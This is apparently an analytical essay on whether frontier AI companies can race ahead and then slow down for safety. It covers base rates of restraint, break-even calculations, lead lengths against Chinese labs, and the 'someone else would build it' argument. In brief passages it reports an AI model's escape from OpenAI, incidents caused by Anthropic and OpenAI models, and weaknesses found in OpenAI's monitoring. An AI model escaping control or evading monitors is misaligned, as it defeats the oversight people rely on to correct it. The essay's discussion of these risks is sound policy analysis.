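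Grace's list is good evidence that people don't always build what is profitable. It's weaker evidence that a leading developer will stop itself, because in many of her examples someone other than the developer stopped the work. Regulators blocked the vaccine trials, and voters or their governments restricted nuclear power. Korzekwa suggests that regulators can resist so much pressure because people blame them when something they approved goes wrong but rarely give them credit when it goes well. The head of an AI company, by contrast, gets a great deal of credit and money when a product goes well.

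Korzekwa's main doubt about such cases is whether anyone who could have built the technology would have received the benefit. He estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits of one to ten trillion dollars a year and cost perhaps a thousandth of that, but most of the benefit would go to people who hadn't paid for it. He expects an AI developer to capture more of the value it creates.

Restraint of this kind can also end quickly. Climate scientists had long treated geoengineering research as taboo. Then Paul Crutzen, an influential climate scientist, published a paper on geoengineering in 2006, and the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold within two years.

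### Is there a base rate?

Nobody has a good enough list of cases to calculate a base rate for how often leaders in earlier technologies stopped when they could have gone on. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, AI Impacts' collection of cases in which people resisted a tempting technology, included three cases that AI Impacts had investigated and eleven others that merely looked plausible. The researcher Matthijs Maas has found about 160 possible cases of delay or restraint, but says many still need much more analysis.

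The reasons for stopping are often unclear too. Maas argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that early electric cars lost out partly because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine. Poor batteries are an obvious alternative explanation, and if they were the main reason, the case is not an example of restraint.

People also tend to remember weapons that were built, such as the hydrogen bomb, better than weapons that weren't, so Maas thinks we underestimate how often people hold back. This is probably right, but researchers who look for restraint will find more of it than a random sample would contain. Maas also reports that states abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they started or considered. That's encouraging for arms control, but none of those states was ahead of the United States or the Soviet Union, so their decisions don't provide much evidence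 about what a leader would do.

Giving up a weapon and delaying a commercial product also lead to different losses. A government that gives up a weapon has no customers to lose but may become less secure, though an older weapon may still protect it. A company that delays a product loses sales and perhaps its best staff, though it can usually sell the product later. Leading AI companies could face both kinds of loss, since their models earn money now and governments think the same models will matter in war. Maas says past restraint was easier when a technology had no profitable uses during its development, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He finds these conditions weak or absent in AI.

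In the five main cases, leaders stopped three times. Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates a rate from a small sample by adding one imaginary stop and one imaginary failure to stop, gives a chance of four in seven, or 57 percent. But the leader went ahead in both cases where it was developing a new weapon that it thought might be decisive. For those two cases alone, the rule gives a 25 percent chance of stopping. If every possible rate seemed equally likely at the start, two failures to stop would still leave a 5 percent chance that the true rate is above 63 percent. These estimates also treat the cases as a random sample, which they aren't.

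These five cases give no useful base rate for the plan to lead first and slow down later. Nobody in them clearly got ahead while promising to stop near the danger and then reached the point where they had to keep the promise. Truman's condition was never met, and Eisenhower's promise concerned a date two months away. America tried to use its atomic monopoly to get international control and failed, but that is only one case. Critics can fairly say that history offers no clear example of the plan working, though hardly anyone has tried it.

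## Whether racing gains more useful time than it uses up

The fifth premise of the lead-then-slow plan is that a lead gains more useful time than the race for it uses up. Simple arithmetic shows what this would require, using made-up numbers because nobody knows the real ones.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose that without the careful developer, other companies would reach the dangerous threshold 36 months from now. If the careful developer joins the race, its money, talent and discoveries speed everyone up, and it reaches the edge of the threshold in month 28. This brings the danger forward by eight months, a speed-up labeled A. In return, the developer gets a four-month lead, L, and uses all of it for safety work before its nearest rival reaches the same point in month 32.

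So even if everything goes to plan, the world has 32 months, instead of 36, before somebody crosses the threshold. Racing can still come out ahead if the last four months are worth more than ordinary ones, because researchers then have better models to study and AI systems to help them. If each late month is worth w ordinary months, racing gives the equivalent of 28 + 4w ordinary months of safety work, and staying out gives 36. The two are equal when w is 2, so the world gains if a late month is worth three ordinary ones, which gives racing 40, and loses if it is worth one and a half, which gives racing 34.

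In general, racing pays only if w is greater than A divided by L.

That assumes the developer is certain to stop. If the chance that it stops is p, racing gives 28 + 4pw on average, and w has to be greater than A/(pL) for racing to come out ahead. With p at one half, the break-even value of w doubles to 4. The value of p is probably well below 1, because the developer has more to lose by stopping as the threshold approaches, judges the danger for itself, and has to notice the threshold. If it has a 70 percent chance of noticing in time and a 70 percent chance of stopping once it has noticed, the chance that it does both is 49 percent, so one half is not an especially pessimistic value for p.

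| Months of speed-up (A) | Months of lead (L) | w needed if the developer is sure to stop | w needed if it stops half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | 7 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 12 | 2 | 6 | 12 |

A developer that hardly speeds anyone up can justify racing even if late months are no more valuable than early ones, but a developer that speeds everyone up by a year to win a two-month lead can justify it only if late months are far more valuable than early ones.

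### Changing the assumptions

This calculation treats all eight lost months as ordinary ones, which may make the plan look better than it is. If two of them come from the valuable period just before the threshold, racing loses 6 + 2w to gain 4w, so it is worthwhile only if w is greater than 3. If four of them do, racing loses 4 + 4w to gain 4w, which is a net loss however large w is. This could easily happen, because a leading developer's discoveries about using AI to do AI research would speed up the last stretch more than the early years.

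The calculation also treats twice as much time as twice as good, which is wrong if safety takes a fixed amount of work. Suppose the work takes 38 ordinary months. If w is 3, racing gives 40 months, which is enough, while staying out gives only 36. If the work takes 60 months, neither gives enough, and the difference between them hardly matters.

Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, takes roughly the second view in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He doesn't believe researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI systems speed up their work. If he's right, four late months won't be enough to make the risk very small at any plausible w. Carlsmith is more hopeful and thinks even limited or temporary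 restraint can make a significant difference. Both could be right, since four months might lower the risk a good deal and still leave it very high.

Another assumption is that without the careful developer, nobody would stop at the threshold. If whoever leads in its absence has a 10 percent chance of stopping for four months, staying out is worth 36 + 0.4w. If the careful developer would stop half the time, w then has to be greater than 5, rather than 4, for racing to be worth more. This assumption therefore matters less than the others, unless the rivals are more careful than their critics think.

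The date we count from matters more. A company that has raced for years has already caused much of its speed-up and can't undo it. If six of the eight months are gone, continuing uses up only two more, and the first row of the table applies. Someone could therefore think that founding Anthropic was a mistake and that closing it now would be another. This reasoning is correct for a single decision but dangerous as a habit, because a company that repeats the calculation every year, each time leaving out the acceleration it has already caused, may never find a year in which racing seems to use up more time than it gains.

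Finally, the calculation covers only time. A careful developer might also handle a dangerous system better than the rival that would otherwise have built it first. That would be a reason to race even when racing loses time, but the claim needs separate evidence.

### How long are the leads?

For a single company, the lead is probably shorter than the four months in the example. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, he counted three to five American companies that could make frontier or near-frontier models, so a leader's nearest rival is likely to be close. If the lead is only two months, each late month has to be worth more than four ordinary ones, even for a company that is certain to stop.

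ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) cites a finding by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Epoch dates models by their public release, but Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models inside the company for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The article therefore adds about two months to the American lead.

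Less precise estimates roughly agree. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the lag at several months or more. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* says that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, but that Chinese laboratories are "not far behind" in model intelligence. When the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed American investors in early 2025, Amodei wrote that its model came close to American models seven to ten months older (quoted in Maginative's *Anthropic’s CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls, Calls DeepSeek’s Advances “Expected”*). These estimates use different methods, but they give no sign that the gap has closed or widened much in nearly two years.

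A seven-month lead would help the plan a lot, because with a speed-up of eight months, w would only have to exceed about 1.1. But no American company can use the whole lead alone, because an American rival would overtake it long before a Chinese one did. Using all seven months would require a government, or an agreement among the leading American companies.

### Rivals that copy

How long a lead lasts also depends on what the leader does during the pause. ChinaTalk compares Chinese AI companies to a cyclist who rides close behind another rider to face less wind. These companies can train their own models on the answers of American ones (distillation), use methods that others have already shown to work, or wait a few months and buy the same training data for much less.

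The article builds on an estimate by IFP, an American think tank. The leading American companies have about sixteen times as much computing power for AI as the leading Chinese ones. IFP estimates that this should give them a lead of about thirteen months, based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past. It then estimates that distillation lets the Chinese companies recover about six and a half of those months. The evidence for the distillation estimate is scarce, and other estimates vary. ChinaTalk's author concludes that without any of these ways of following, China would be thirteen to fourteen months behind.

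Now suppose the leader in our example stops training but keeps selling its best model. Its rivals can keep learning from that model until they have nearly caught up. If the leader keeps the model to itself, they have nothing to copy. Suppose this halves their speed. The four-month lead then lasts eight months, and the break-even value of w falls from 2 to 1.

This is a real point in the plan's favor, but a company that withholds its best model loses sales as well as progress. It could instead sell the model and try to prevent copying. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for customers who are trying to extract it. Anthropic reports early evidence that these defenses cut the data taken by distillers by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. But when a model works as a programmer, customers can still see which files it edits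 and which tests it runs, and a rival can train on that. AI research is mostly programming, so rivals can keep copying in the area where a jump would be most dangerous.

### Two careful developers

Carlsmith warns that leads will be short if everybody races to get one. Suppose a second careful developer does the same calculation as the first and joins the race. Together they bring the threshold forward by twelve months, and the one in front leads by only two. The pair then gain more useful time than they use up only if w is greater than 6, but each believed that a w of 2 was enough because it calculated as if it were the only careful developer.

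A leader might also never think its lead was long enough to let it slow down. On a visit to Washington, the researcher Zilan Qian kept hearing that America should get further ahead of China so that it could feel comfortable slowing down. She asked people how far ahead was far enough, and none of them had a clear answer. From the policies they favored, she concluded that they wanted the largest lead possible. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes the obstacle as more psychological than technical. Americans who are anxious about China look for signs that it's catching up, for example in its supply of electricity or engineers, even while its models stay months behind.

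That would invalidate the calculation, in which a longer lead always helps. If a leader responds to a four-month lead by trying for a six-month lead, the extra racing adds to A without raising the chance of stopping. A leader who wanted to avoid this would name in advance the lead at which it would start to slow down. As far as Qian could find, nobody in Washington had named one.

### How much does racing speed everyone up?

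A is harder to measure than L because no one can observe what would have happened without the careful developer. Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field but doesn't estimate by how much. He says Anthropic has tried for six years to manage this tension and has made many mistakes.

If Anthropic had never existed, other companies would have hired many of its researchers and bought many of its chips. Some of its investors would have put their money into OpenAI, and others would have stayed out of AI. Its rivals would have felt less pressure to release their models early. Some of these effects would have sped up AI development and others would have slowed it, and people who know the industry well could disagree about the total by a factor of ten. A company that joins a crowded race probably adds less to it than one that starts it, so critics' guess that OpenAI's early work sped the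 industry up by a few years doesn't carry over to Anthropic.

The Chinese figures allow a rough estimate for a whole country. Suppose American companies had never raced, leaving Chinese companies with nobody to copy. On ChinaTalk's figures, the Chinese companies would reach the threshold thirteen or fourteen months later than American companies would have reached it by racing. American racing thus brings the threshold forward by about thirteen and a half months and gives America a lead of about seven months. The ratio of the first to the second is a little under 2. If America had only a 50% chance of using its lead for safety, w would have to be almost 4.

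The estimate is close to the made-up example only by coincidence, and it could be far off. Without the American example, Chinese companies might have invested much less and arrived years later, so the real A could be larger. Or some other country could have taken America's place, which would make A smaller. ChinaTalk's author was answering a different question, whether America could slow down now without losing its lead, and thinks it probably could. But the estimate does show that copying hurts the plan both by shortening the lead and by letting the leader's progress speed up the people behind it.

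### What is an early month worth?

The defenders' best argument is that w is high. Amodei argues that it is, because he thinks supporters of a pause in 2023 could not answer the question "what would you do with the extra time?" In his view, alignment researchers could learn little from that year's models. If he's right, w is large mainly because early months were worth so little, and little was lost when racing removed some of them in 2023.

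Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of Anthropic's scaling policy, disagreed in *We're Not Ready* (2023). He wrote that researchers could already learn "a huge amount" about alignment and other things by studying existing models, and he found it hard to rule out that somewhat larger models would be catastrophically dangerous. If it had been up to him, the whole world would have paused then. He was married to Anthropic's president and through her had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, which, if anything, gave him reason to oppose a pause.

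We now know that the next few sizes of model didn't cause a catastrophe, but not how much people would have learned by spending an extra year on the 2023 models. Amodei is surely right that nobody could have studied a swarm of agents breaking into other companies' computers before such swarms existed. But Karnofsky also said that information security would take years, and that work doesn't depend on having clever models to study. Anthropic was still fixing thousands of security problems during its winter delay, and at least some of that work could have been done earlier. Laws and outside inspectors also take years to set up. Amodei himself says that more time for public deliberation is surely a good thing, and the public can use earlier months for that as well as later ones.

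The value of w, the number of early months that one late month is worth, probably differs between kinds of work. Suppose half the work is research on capable models, where a late month is worth five early ones, and half is security and law, where it is worth one. The average is 3. Racing then gives 40 ordinary months' worth of work if the developer is sure to stop, compared with 36 without racing, but only 34 if it stops half the time. The average also makes the plan look somewhat better than it is, because extra research can't replace a law that nobody had time to pass.

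The extra year or two Amodei hopes for is also three to six times as long as the company's lead in the example, and he wants companies and governments to gain it by coordinating. His argument about w therefore supports a joint slowdown better than it supports one company getting ahead and slowing down alone.

### Saving the pause for later

Carl Shulman, who has written about the risks of advanced AI for many years, gave another reason to wait when he explained why he hadn't signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. He argued that people's willingness to pause is limited and that a pause will do much more good later, when more is at stake. He thought a voluntary pause in 2023 would have used up some of that willingness for little benefit, and would have needed a lot of political support compared with other requests, such as intense work on alignment and giving governments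 the ability to supervise the companies. He favored requiring companies to report on the training of powerful new models, since this would slow progress only a little and would let governments step in once they saw danger coming.

To illustrate his argument, suppose that people will accept six months of pausing in total, and that each late month is worth three early ones. Saving all six months for later is then worth 18 early months, while using two now and four later is worth 14 (2 + 4 × 3).

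Supporters of an early pause deny that the six months are fixed. They say that many people don't support a pause because they think it's impossible, and that seeing one happen would change their minds. An early pause would also produce things a later one would need, such as rules about what has to stop and inspectors who know how to check. Supporters also argue that something as important as stopping AI shouldn't be tried for the first time when it has to work. In the example, the early pause is the better choice if it makes people willing to pause for at least six more weeks later on.

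Racing might not gain more useful time than it uses up. Governments learned a lot from COVID-19 about making vaccines quickly, but they also used up much of the public's patience with lockdowns, and opponents of lockdowns have since had years to organize. An AI pause that seemed to prevent nothing could also use up the public's patience and give opponents time to organize. But lockdowns kept people in their homes, and most people wouldn't notice if a few companies stopped training larger models for six months.

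The AI companies' behavior in 2026 slightly favors the supporters of early pauses. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the summer and slowed down again before the end of the year. If the first pause had used up their willingness to slow down, they would have been less likely to do it again. But OpenAI's second pause followed another escape by one of its models, so it might have happened even without the practice of the first.

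Shulman's argument is stronger for one company acting alone, because each month it pauses now uses up a month of lead that it could have used later. If everyone pauses together, nobody loses any lead, and the only remaining drawback is political. Shulman said he might think differently about a binding international agreement that all the great powers supported. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that America was serious. He thinks the world needs years of slowdown, so he has less reason than Shulman to save a few months of it for later.

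Even if Shulman's argument is entirely right, it shows only that a company shouldn't have paused in 2023, not that it should have raced. A company could have spent the last few years selling and studying models a little behind the frontier, without pushing its rivals to go faster. Defenders of the lead-then-slow plan sometimes treat a rebuttal of the early pause as a defense of racing, but they still need to justify the speed-up that racing causes.

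### Overhang

A pause can also lose some of the time it gains. Suppose a government bans large training runs for a year but lets companies keep buying chips and inventing better methods. When the ban ends, the companies can use all the chips and methods they've accumulated at once, and capabilities may jump most of the way to where they would have been without the ban. The unused chips and methods are called an overhang. Carlsmith worries that such a jump could harm a society that hadn't adapted to it.

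In 2023, Karnofsky wanted a pause that covered better chips and algorithms as well as larger models, but he feared that campaigning for one might produce only a partial pause. The partial pause might end because somebody found a way to scale that it didn't cover, or because people decided that its supporters had raised a false alarm. Progress could then be much faster than if nobody had paused, and the international race more intense.

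He thought some partial pauses could be good. If the US Congress, with broad public support, had passed a moratorium on training runs larger than those at the time, it would probably have been good in his view, even with weak enforcement and no limits on chips. It would have shown other countries how serious the danger was. He thought a scaling pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was spotty, chips and algorithms kept improving, and the next president was likely to cancel it. He said he had very low confidence in the first judgment and called the second a guess.

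The overhang objection, usually raised against pausing early, also applies to the lead-then-slow plan. While the careful developer spends its four months on safety, its suppliers keep delivering chips and some of its researchers keep having ideas. If it makes up half of the lost progress soon after restarting, it has gained only two late months. The break-even value of w then rises from 2 to 4, or to 8 if the developer stops only half the time. The jump in progress after restarting also begins at the edge of the dangerous threshold, whereas a jump in 2024 would have begun from models that could barely use a computer.

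Defenders can also appeal to overhang. If the careful developer had stayed out, chips and ideas might have piled up until a rival took scaling seriously, and progress would then have been faster than usual. In that case, racing used up fewer than eight months. If three of those months would have been lost anyway, A is 5 and w must exceed 1.25. How much this helps depends on whether chipmakers would have built nearly as many AI chips without the race. They probably wouldn't have, since the race is why they have so many customers.

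### If the last months go by quickly

Defenders of the plan count on recursive self-improvement to make late months more valuable, but it may also shorten the lead.

Suppose that near the threshold AI makes all research ten times faster, for the rival as well as for the leader. The rival then closes a four-month lead in about twelve days. Safety researchers get ten times as much done each day but have only a tenth as many days, so the lead gives them the same amount of research as before. The speedup therefore makes late months more valuable without helping the plan.

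The plan does better if AI speeds up safety research more than it speeds up the rival. That could happen if the leader kept its best systems to itself, or gave them to its safety teams first. Anthropic's new rule does this to a small extent by making capabilities researchers wait 14 days for each new frontier model. But AI could also speed up the rival more. Capability improvements are often easy to measure, and AI systems are good at work where they can check the result. Safety is harder to check, and people may want to read the arguments themselves, which takes as long as before. If safety research becomes only three times faster while the rival becomes ten times faster, the four-month lead is worth less than a third of what it was, and w would have to start above 6 for racing to break even.

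Faster progress also makes it harder to stop in time. Stopping a month too late is much worse than stopping a month too early, so a sensible leader would stop early, but to do so it has to know roughly how close it is to the point of danger. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests at least every three months. If research went ten times faster, two and a half years of ordinary progress would happen in three months, and the company would have to test every nine days to have no more progress between tests than before.

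## The reply that stopping alone hands the frontier to less careful developers

A careful developer might have a good reason to stay in the race even if racing uses up more time than it gains. According to the replacement argument, if it stops, the companies that carry on will build the dangerous systems instead, and may do so less carefully. Anthropic gave a version of this argument when it withdrew its pause commitment, and governments make a similar argument about China.

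At full strength, the argument has four premises:

1. Rivals will soon reach the same capabilities, whatever the careful company does.
2. Those rivals are less careful.
3. A careful company at the frontier lowers the risk through its research on the most capable models, the example it sets for rivals, and its weight with governments.
4. A company that leaves the frontier gives all this up.

If all four are true, stopping alone may make a company's staff feel better, but it doesn't make anyone safer. The argument also holds despite most of the doubts about promises, because it doesn't require the company to slow down later, only to be better than whoever would lead without it.

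Holden Karnofsky defended the claim about rivals in a 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. He thinks too many of those involved in AI want to race, so he rejects the common view that every company would gladly leave the race if the others left too. If he's right, the rest won't follow just because one company leaves.

### Fifteen percent and thirty percent

In a LessWrong discussion about Anthropic, a commenter imagined an employee who thinks the chance of doom is 15 percent if Anthropic builds AGI and 30 percent if another company does. The numbers are only illustrative, but someone who believed them could find 15 percent horrifying and still want Anthropic to build AGI first.

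But taking part doesn't lower the risk by the full 15 points, because Anthropic may not be first and its presence may make everyone hurry. Let q be its chance of being first, and r the percentage points that its presence adds to the risk, whoever wins. If Anthropic stays out, the risk is 30 percent. If it takes part, the risk is 15 + r percent when it wins and 30 + r percent when it loses, which averages 30 − 15q + r. So taking part lowers the risk only if r is less than 15q.

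If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of being first, it lowers the overall risk only if r, the risk it adds, is below 5 points. If it adds 3 points, the overall risk falls from 30 to 28 percent. If it adds 8, the overall risk rises to 33 percent, even though Anthropic is twice as careful as its rivals.

Nobody has measured r. One critic guessed in 2023 that Anthropic's existence had brought advanced AI forward by three to five months, mainly by pushing OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner. A defender replied that releasing a product months early doesn't bring dangerous AI forward by as much, and that one more company adds little pressure in a crowded field, though he had worried more about this in mid-2022, before ChatGPT. Even if they had agreed on the number of months, they would still have needed to estimate how much risk each month adds.

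The calculation also assumes that the danger ends once somebody has built the system. Suppose Anthropic builds its system first, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and a rival builds one a year later with the usual 30 percent risk. The chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 15 percent plus 30 percent of the remaining 85, or 40.5 percent, which is worse than the 30 percent risk if only the rival builds one. For Anthropic's lead to help, it has to bring the rival's later risk below about 18 percent, perhaps by giving the rival a working safety method or by persuading governments to restrain it. This comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, since a rival that came first would have followers too. Still, coming first has to change what other developers do afterward, and careful engineering inside one company doesn't guarantee that.

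Some critics reject the numbers. *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* asks what positive difference it makes if Anthropic builds a system that kills everyone a bit before OpenAI would have. If both companies are almost certain to fail, the difference is very small. If the risk is 95 percent for Anthropic and 97 percent for a rival, a one-in-three chance of Anthropic winning justifies adding at most two-thirds of a percentage point of risk. People who think alignment is nearly hopeless and people who think it's difficult can therefore accept the same formula and still disagree about whether Anthropic should exist.

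### Are the rivals less careful?

The best recent comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organized the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. The institute collected evidence on nine companies, and seven outside experts graded them in six areas, from A (4 points) to F (0). The table gives the overall scores and the scores for three of the areas.

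| Company | Overall score | Safety framework | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B− | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C− | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | C− | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The experts scored Anthropic highest, but how much the difference matters depends on who would take its place. Anthropic scored two points above xAI but only 0.38 above OpenAI, and if Anthropic stopped tomorrow, OpenAI and Google would lead. The relevant comparison is therefore with those two companies, though defenders of the replacement argument tend to have the most reckless developer in mind.

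Anthropic and OpenAI also received the same D+ for existential safety, the area closest to the 15 and 30 percent in the example. This grade covers their plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people. Reviewers found that none of the top three had an explicit safety strategy, and one called Anthropic's plan for reducing the danger "sensible but entirely inadequate." The Future of Life Institute warned that companies present their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences are marginal for the largest risks.

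Some of the differences affect whether a company could stop itself. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, the reviewers couldn't tell which internal body could halt a release without the executives' agreement. Anthropic has an officer responsible for its scaling policy and commissions outside reviews of its risk reports, though one reviewer complained that its safety evaluations weren't independently audited. Anthropic had also refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model, over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract, but reviewers criticized some of its other military work.

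The grades have weaknesses. The institute relied on what companies published or chose to tell it, and couldn't check most of it. Ten of the 37 indicators concern sharing information, so an open company scores better than an equally careful but secretive one. The experts couldn't see how much each company spends on protecting its model weights. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared only the written policies of twelve developers with 65 criteria drawn from fields such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. But a company can write a good policy and then ignore it or, as Anthropic did, rewrite it.

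The institute also stopped collecting evidence on June 3, before the summer's incidents became public. Models from both Anthropic and OpenAI caused those incidents, so they aren't evidence that Anthropic is twice as safe.

Nobody can convert a school grade into a probability of catastrophe, but suppose the risk is 27 percent if Anthropic is first and 30 percent if the rival that would replace it is. A one-in-three chance of being first would then reduce the overall risk by 1 point, so Anthropic's taking part would do harm if it added more than 1 point of risk. Rivals are probably less careful than Anthropic, but for the rivals that matter most, the difference may be too small to justify taking part.

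### Does safety research need a frontier company?

Plenty of safety research doesn't require owning the best model. METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring without building a frontier model. Anyone with enough chips can study the internals of an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights. Many Chinese models are open-weight, and Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average.

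Some research does need the newest models. Studying what happens inside them, or how a change in training affects their behavior, requires the weights and a lot of computing power, which companies rarely give to outsiders. If the last months before the dangerous threshold are the most valuable for research, working seven months behind could be a serious handicap. A company that had left the frontier could ask its former rivals for access, but they could refuse.

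A commenter replying to Samin argued that a company like Anthropic should help on balance because the world spends so little on AI safety, which the commenter put at $0.1 billion, compared with $200 billion on capabilities. A company that added $0.1 billion to each would double safety spending and raise capabilities spending by 0.05 percent. Frontier companies don't split their money evenly, but even one that spent $20 billion on capabilities and $0.1 billion on safety would double safety spending while adding only 10 percent to capabilities spending.

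This is less of a bargain than it looks, because rivals copy what works, so a leading company's discoveries also make their billions more productive. Safety research may also not speed up in proportion to spending if good researchers are scarce. One of the index's reviewers doubted that interpretability, one of the main lines of research at these companies, could be enough, because "detection is not prevention." The commenter's point still has some force for a company that adds a lot of safety research and few new ideas about capabilities, but less for one trying to build the best model in the world.

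### Influence from second place

Amodei concedes that a company can still start a race to the top when it isn't leading, though with less force, and he doesn't say how much less. His main example is recruitment, which requires Anthropic to be somewhere talented people want to work. It doesn't obviously need the best model for that. Rivals can also read a published safety method no matter who wrote it.

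A company that falls too far behind still loses influence, though. If it has few customers and old models, its competitors have little reason to worry about losing recruits to it. A company three months behind the leader would probably keep most of its influence, and one three years behind would lose most of it. That's a guess, but it fits Amodei's description better than the idea that only the leader has influence.

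Setting an example can also do harm. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause, some citing competitors. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board." The index doesn't show who copied whom, and the others had their own commercial reasons to retreat. But if Anthropic gets credit when rivals adopt its good practices, it should also take some blame when they adopt its excuses. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the findings as a sign that the companies' voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

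Careful companies have also used their political influence both for and against regulation. Critics argue that a careful company needs investors and ambitious staff, so it will oppose any rule that would slow it down much. Defenders answer that big companies often support rules that slow a whole industry, since those rules don't put them at a disadvantage. When New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025, one of Anthropic's founders complained that the bill could impose fines of millions of dollars for minor violations and threaten smaller companies. The bill's author replied that it covered only companies spending over $100 million on the final training of their models. By November 2026, Amodei was proposing legal speed limits on recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic would have to obey too.

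### Leaving loudly

A company that stopped because it feared causing human extinction would make news everywhere, which the last premise overlooks. Critics ask when anyone last closed a business worth billions for a reason like that. They think the decision would frighten people, including the staff of other companies and their friends, into taking the risk seriously. It would presumably get even more attention than Coxon's resignation did, though attention doesn't always lead to laws.

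Karnofsky takes this possibility seriously. Speaking for himself, he told Wiblin that no capability threshold would decide when he would halt development. He would want no part in building an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask what stopping could achieve. Announcing a halt might lead to serious regulation or persuade other companies to stop, or people might laugh at the "crazy safety doomers" and carry on. He called this an inherently difficult political judgment.

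Joe Carlsmith also thinks the time may come for Anthropic to leave the frontier. He writes in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that it might then work only on advocacy, or on alignment research that it gives away. Neither man treats the replacement argument as a permanent reason to continue, which makes their version of it more believable. But Anthropic can make a dramatic exit only once, and some of its researchers would go straight to OpenAI or Google.

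### What if every company says it?

Each company can look at the others and conclude that stopping alone would achieve little. Suppose three companies are equally careful, with a 30 percent risk each, but each believes its own risk is 15 percent and the others' is 30. Each has a one-in-three chance of being first and adds 3 points of risk by joining the race. Each therefore estimates that by joining it lowers the overall risk by 2 points. In fact, the risk would be 30 percent if only one company raced, and it is 36 percent with all three.

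At most one company can be right that it is more careful than all the rest, and the leaders of OpenAI and Google presumably trust their own judgment as much as Anthropic's do. The people making this judgment also have money at stake. Carlsmith acknowledges that deciding in favor of safety can cost Anthropic's shareholding employees money, especially its leaders, and potentially a lot if the company drops out. He decided to accept shares for now and keep thinking about it. Another employee said his shares hardly affected his decisions, and a critic replied that people often don't notice what influences them.

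If everyone judged honestly and accurately how careful each company was, the least careful one couldn't use this argument, because nobody worse would take its place. It would have to leave or find another reason to stay. If it left, the next company up would be the least careful and couldn't use the argument either. Eventually only the most careful company would remain, with no rival to fear and so no need to hurry. Real companies don't behave like this because they disagree about who is more careful, and some aren't looking for a moral reason to continue.

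The claim that rivals will get there soon is also much stronger when one company stops than when several do. OpenAI and Google DeepMind could replace Anthropic at the frontier within months. But critics point out that many AI companies were already experimenting with training models to reason at length before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024. They put serious money into the method only after OpenAI had shown that it worked. These critics guess that if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopped, the rest of the world would need another five to ten years. That may be far too high, given how good Chinese models have become since. Still, each company could be right that others would soon take its place, even if no one would soon replace all three.

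### The chemist who takes the job

Philosophers have long argued about whether "someone else would do it" excuses the person who does it. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist with small children who can't find work. An older colleague can get him a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and will advance the research faster.

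A utilitarian, who judges acts only by their consequences, would tell George to take the job. Williams disagreed. He held that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do. If George has to drop his deepest convictions whenever someone worse would take his place, they are hardly his convictions any more, and Williams called this demand an attack on his integrity.

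The best reply is that the people those weapons would kill have no reason to care about George's integrity. If fewer of them die because he took the job, refusing it looks like putting his integrity above their lives. Williams himself took this argument seriously. In his companion example, a captain will have twenty prisoners shot unless a visitor named Jim shoots one of them, which would save the other nineteen. Williams thought Jim should probably shoot.

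A frontier company has a weaker case than Jim does. Jim knows that he will save nineteen people, and the prisoners are begging him to do it. A company can't know that taking part lowers the risk, and most of the people at risk have never heard of the choice it is making.

The argument is also weaker here than in George's case, because a developer can join the AI frontier without replacing another. The laboratory has only one job, so George keeps the eager chemist out by taking it, and he can then work slowly. When Anthropic joined the frontier, OpenAI and Google stayed, and Anthropic can keep its position only by working fast. George's excuse would be much worse if the laboratory hired both chemists and paid a bonus to whoever finished first.

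Some critics refuse to weigh whether the frontier is safer in a more careful developer's hands. They say that if several people are planning to murder Bob, you still may not try to murder him yourself in a way that is slightly less likely to succeed. They favor a firm rule against racing to build something that could kill everyone, because people estimate consequences badly when the stakes are high and the pay is good. They also distrust certainty about what rivals will do, because a general who believes that war is inevitable and only its length is undecided will never feel responsible for starting one.

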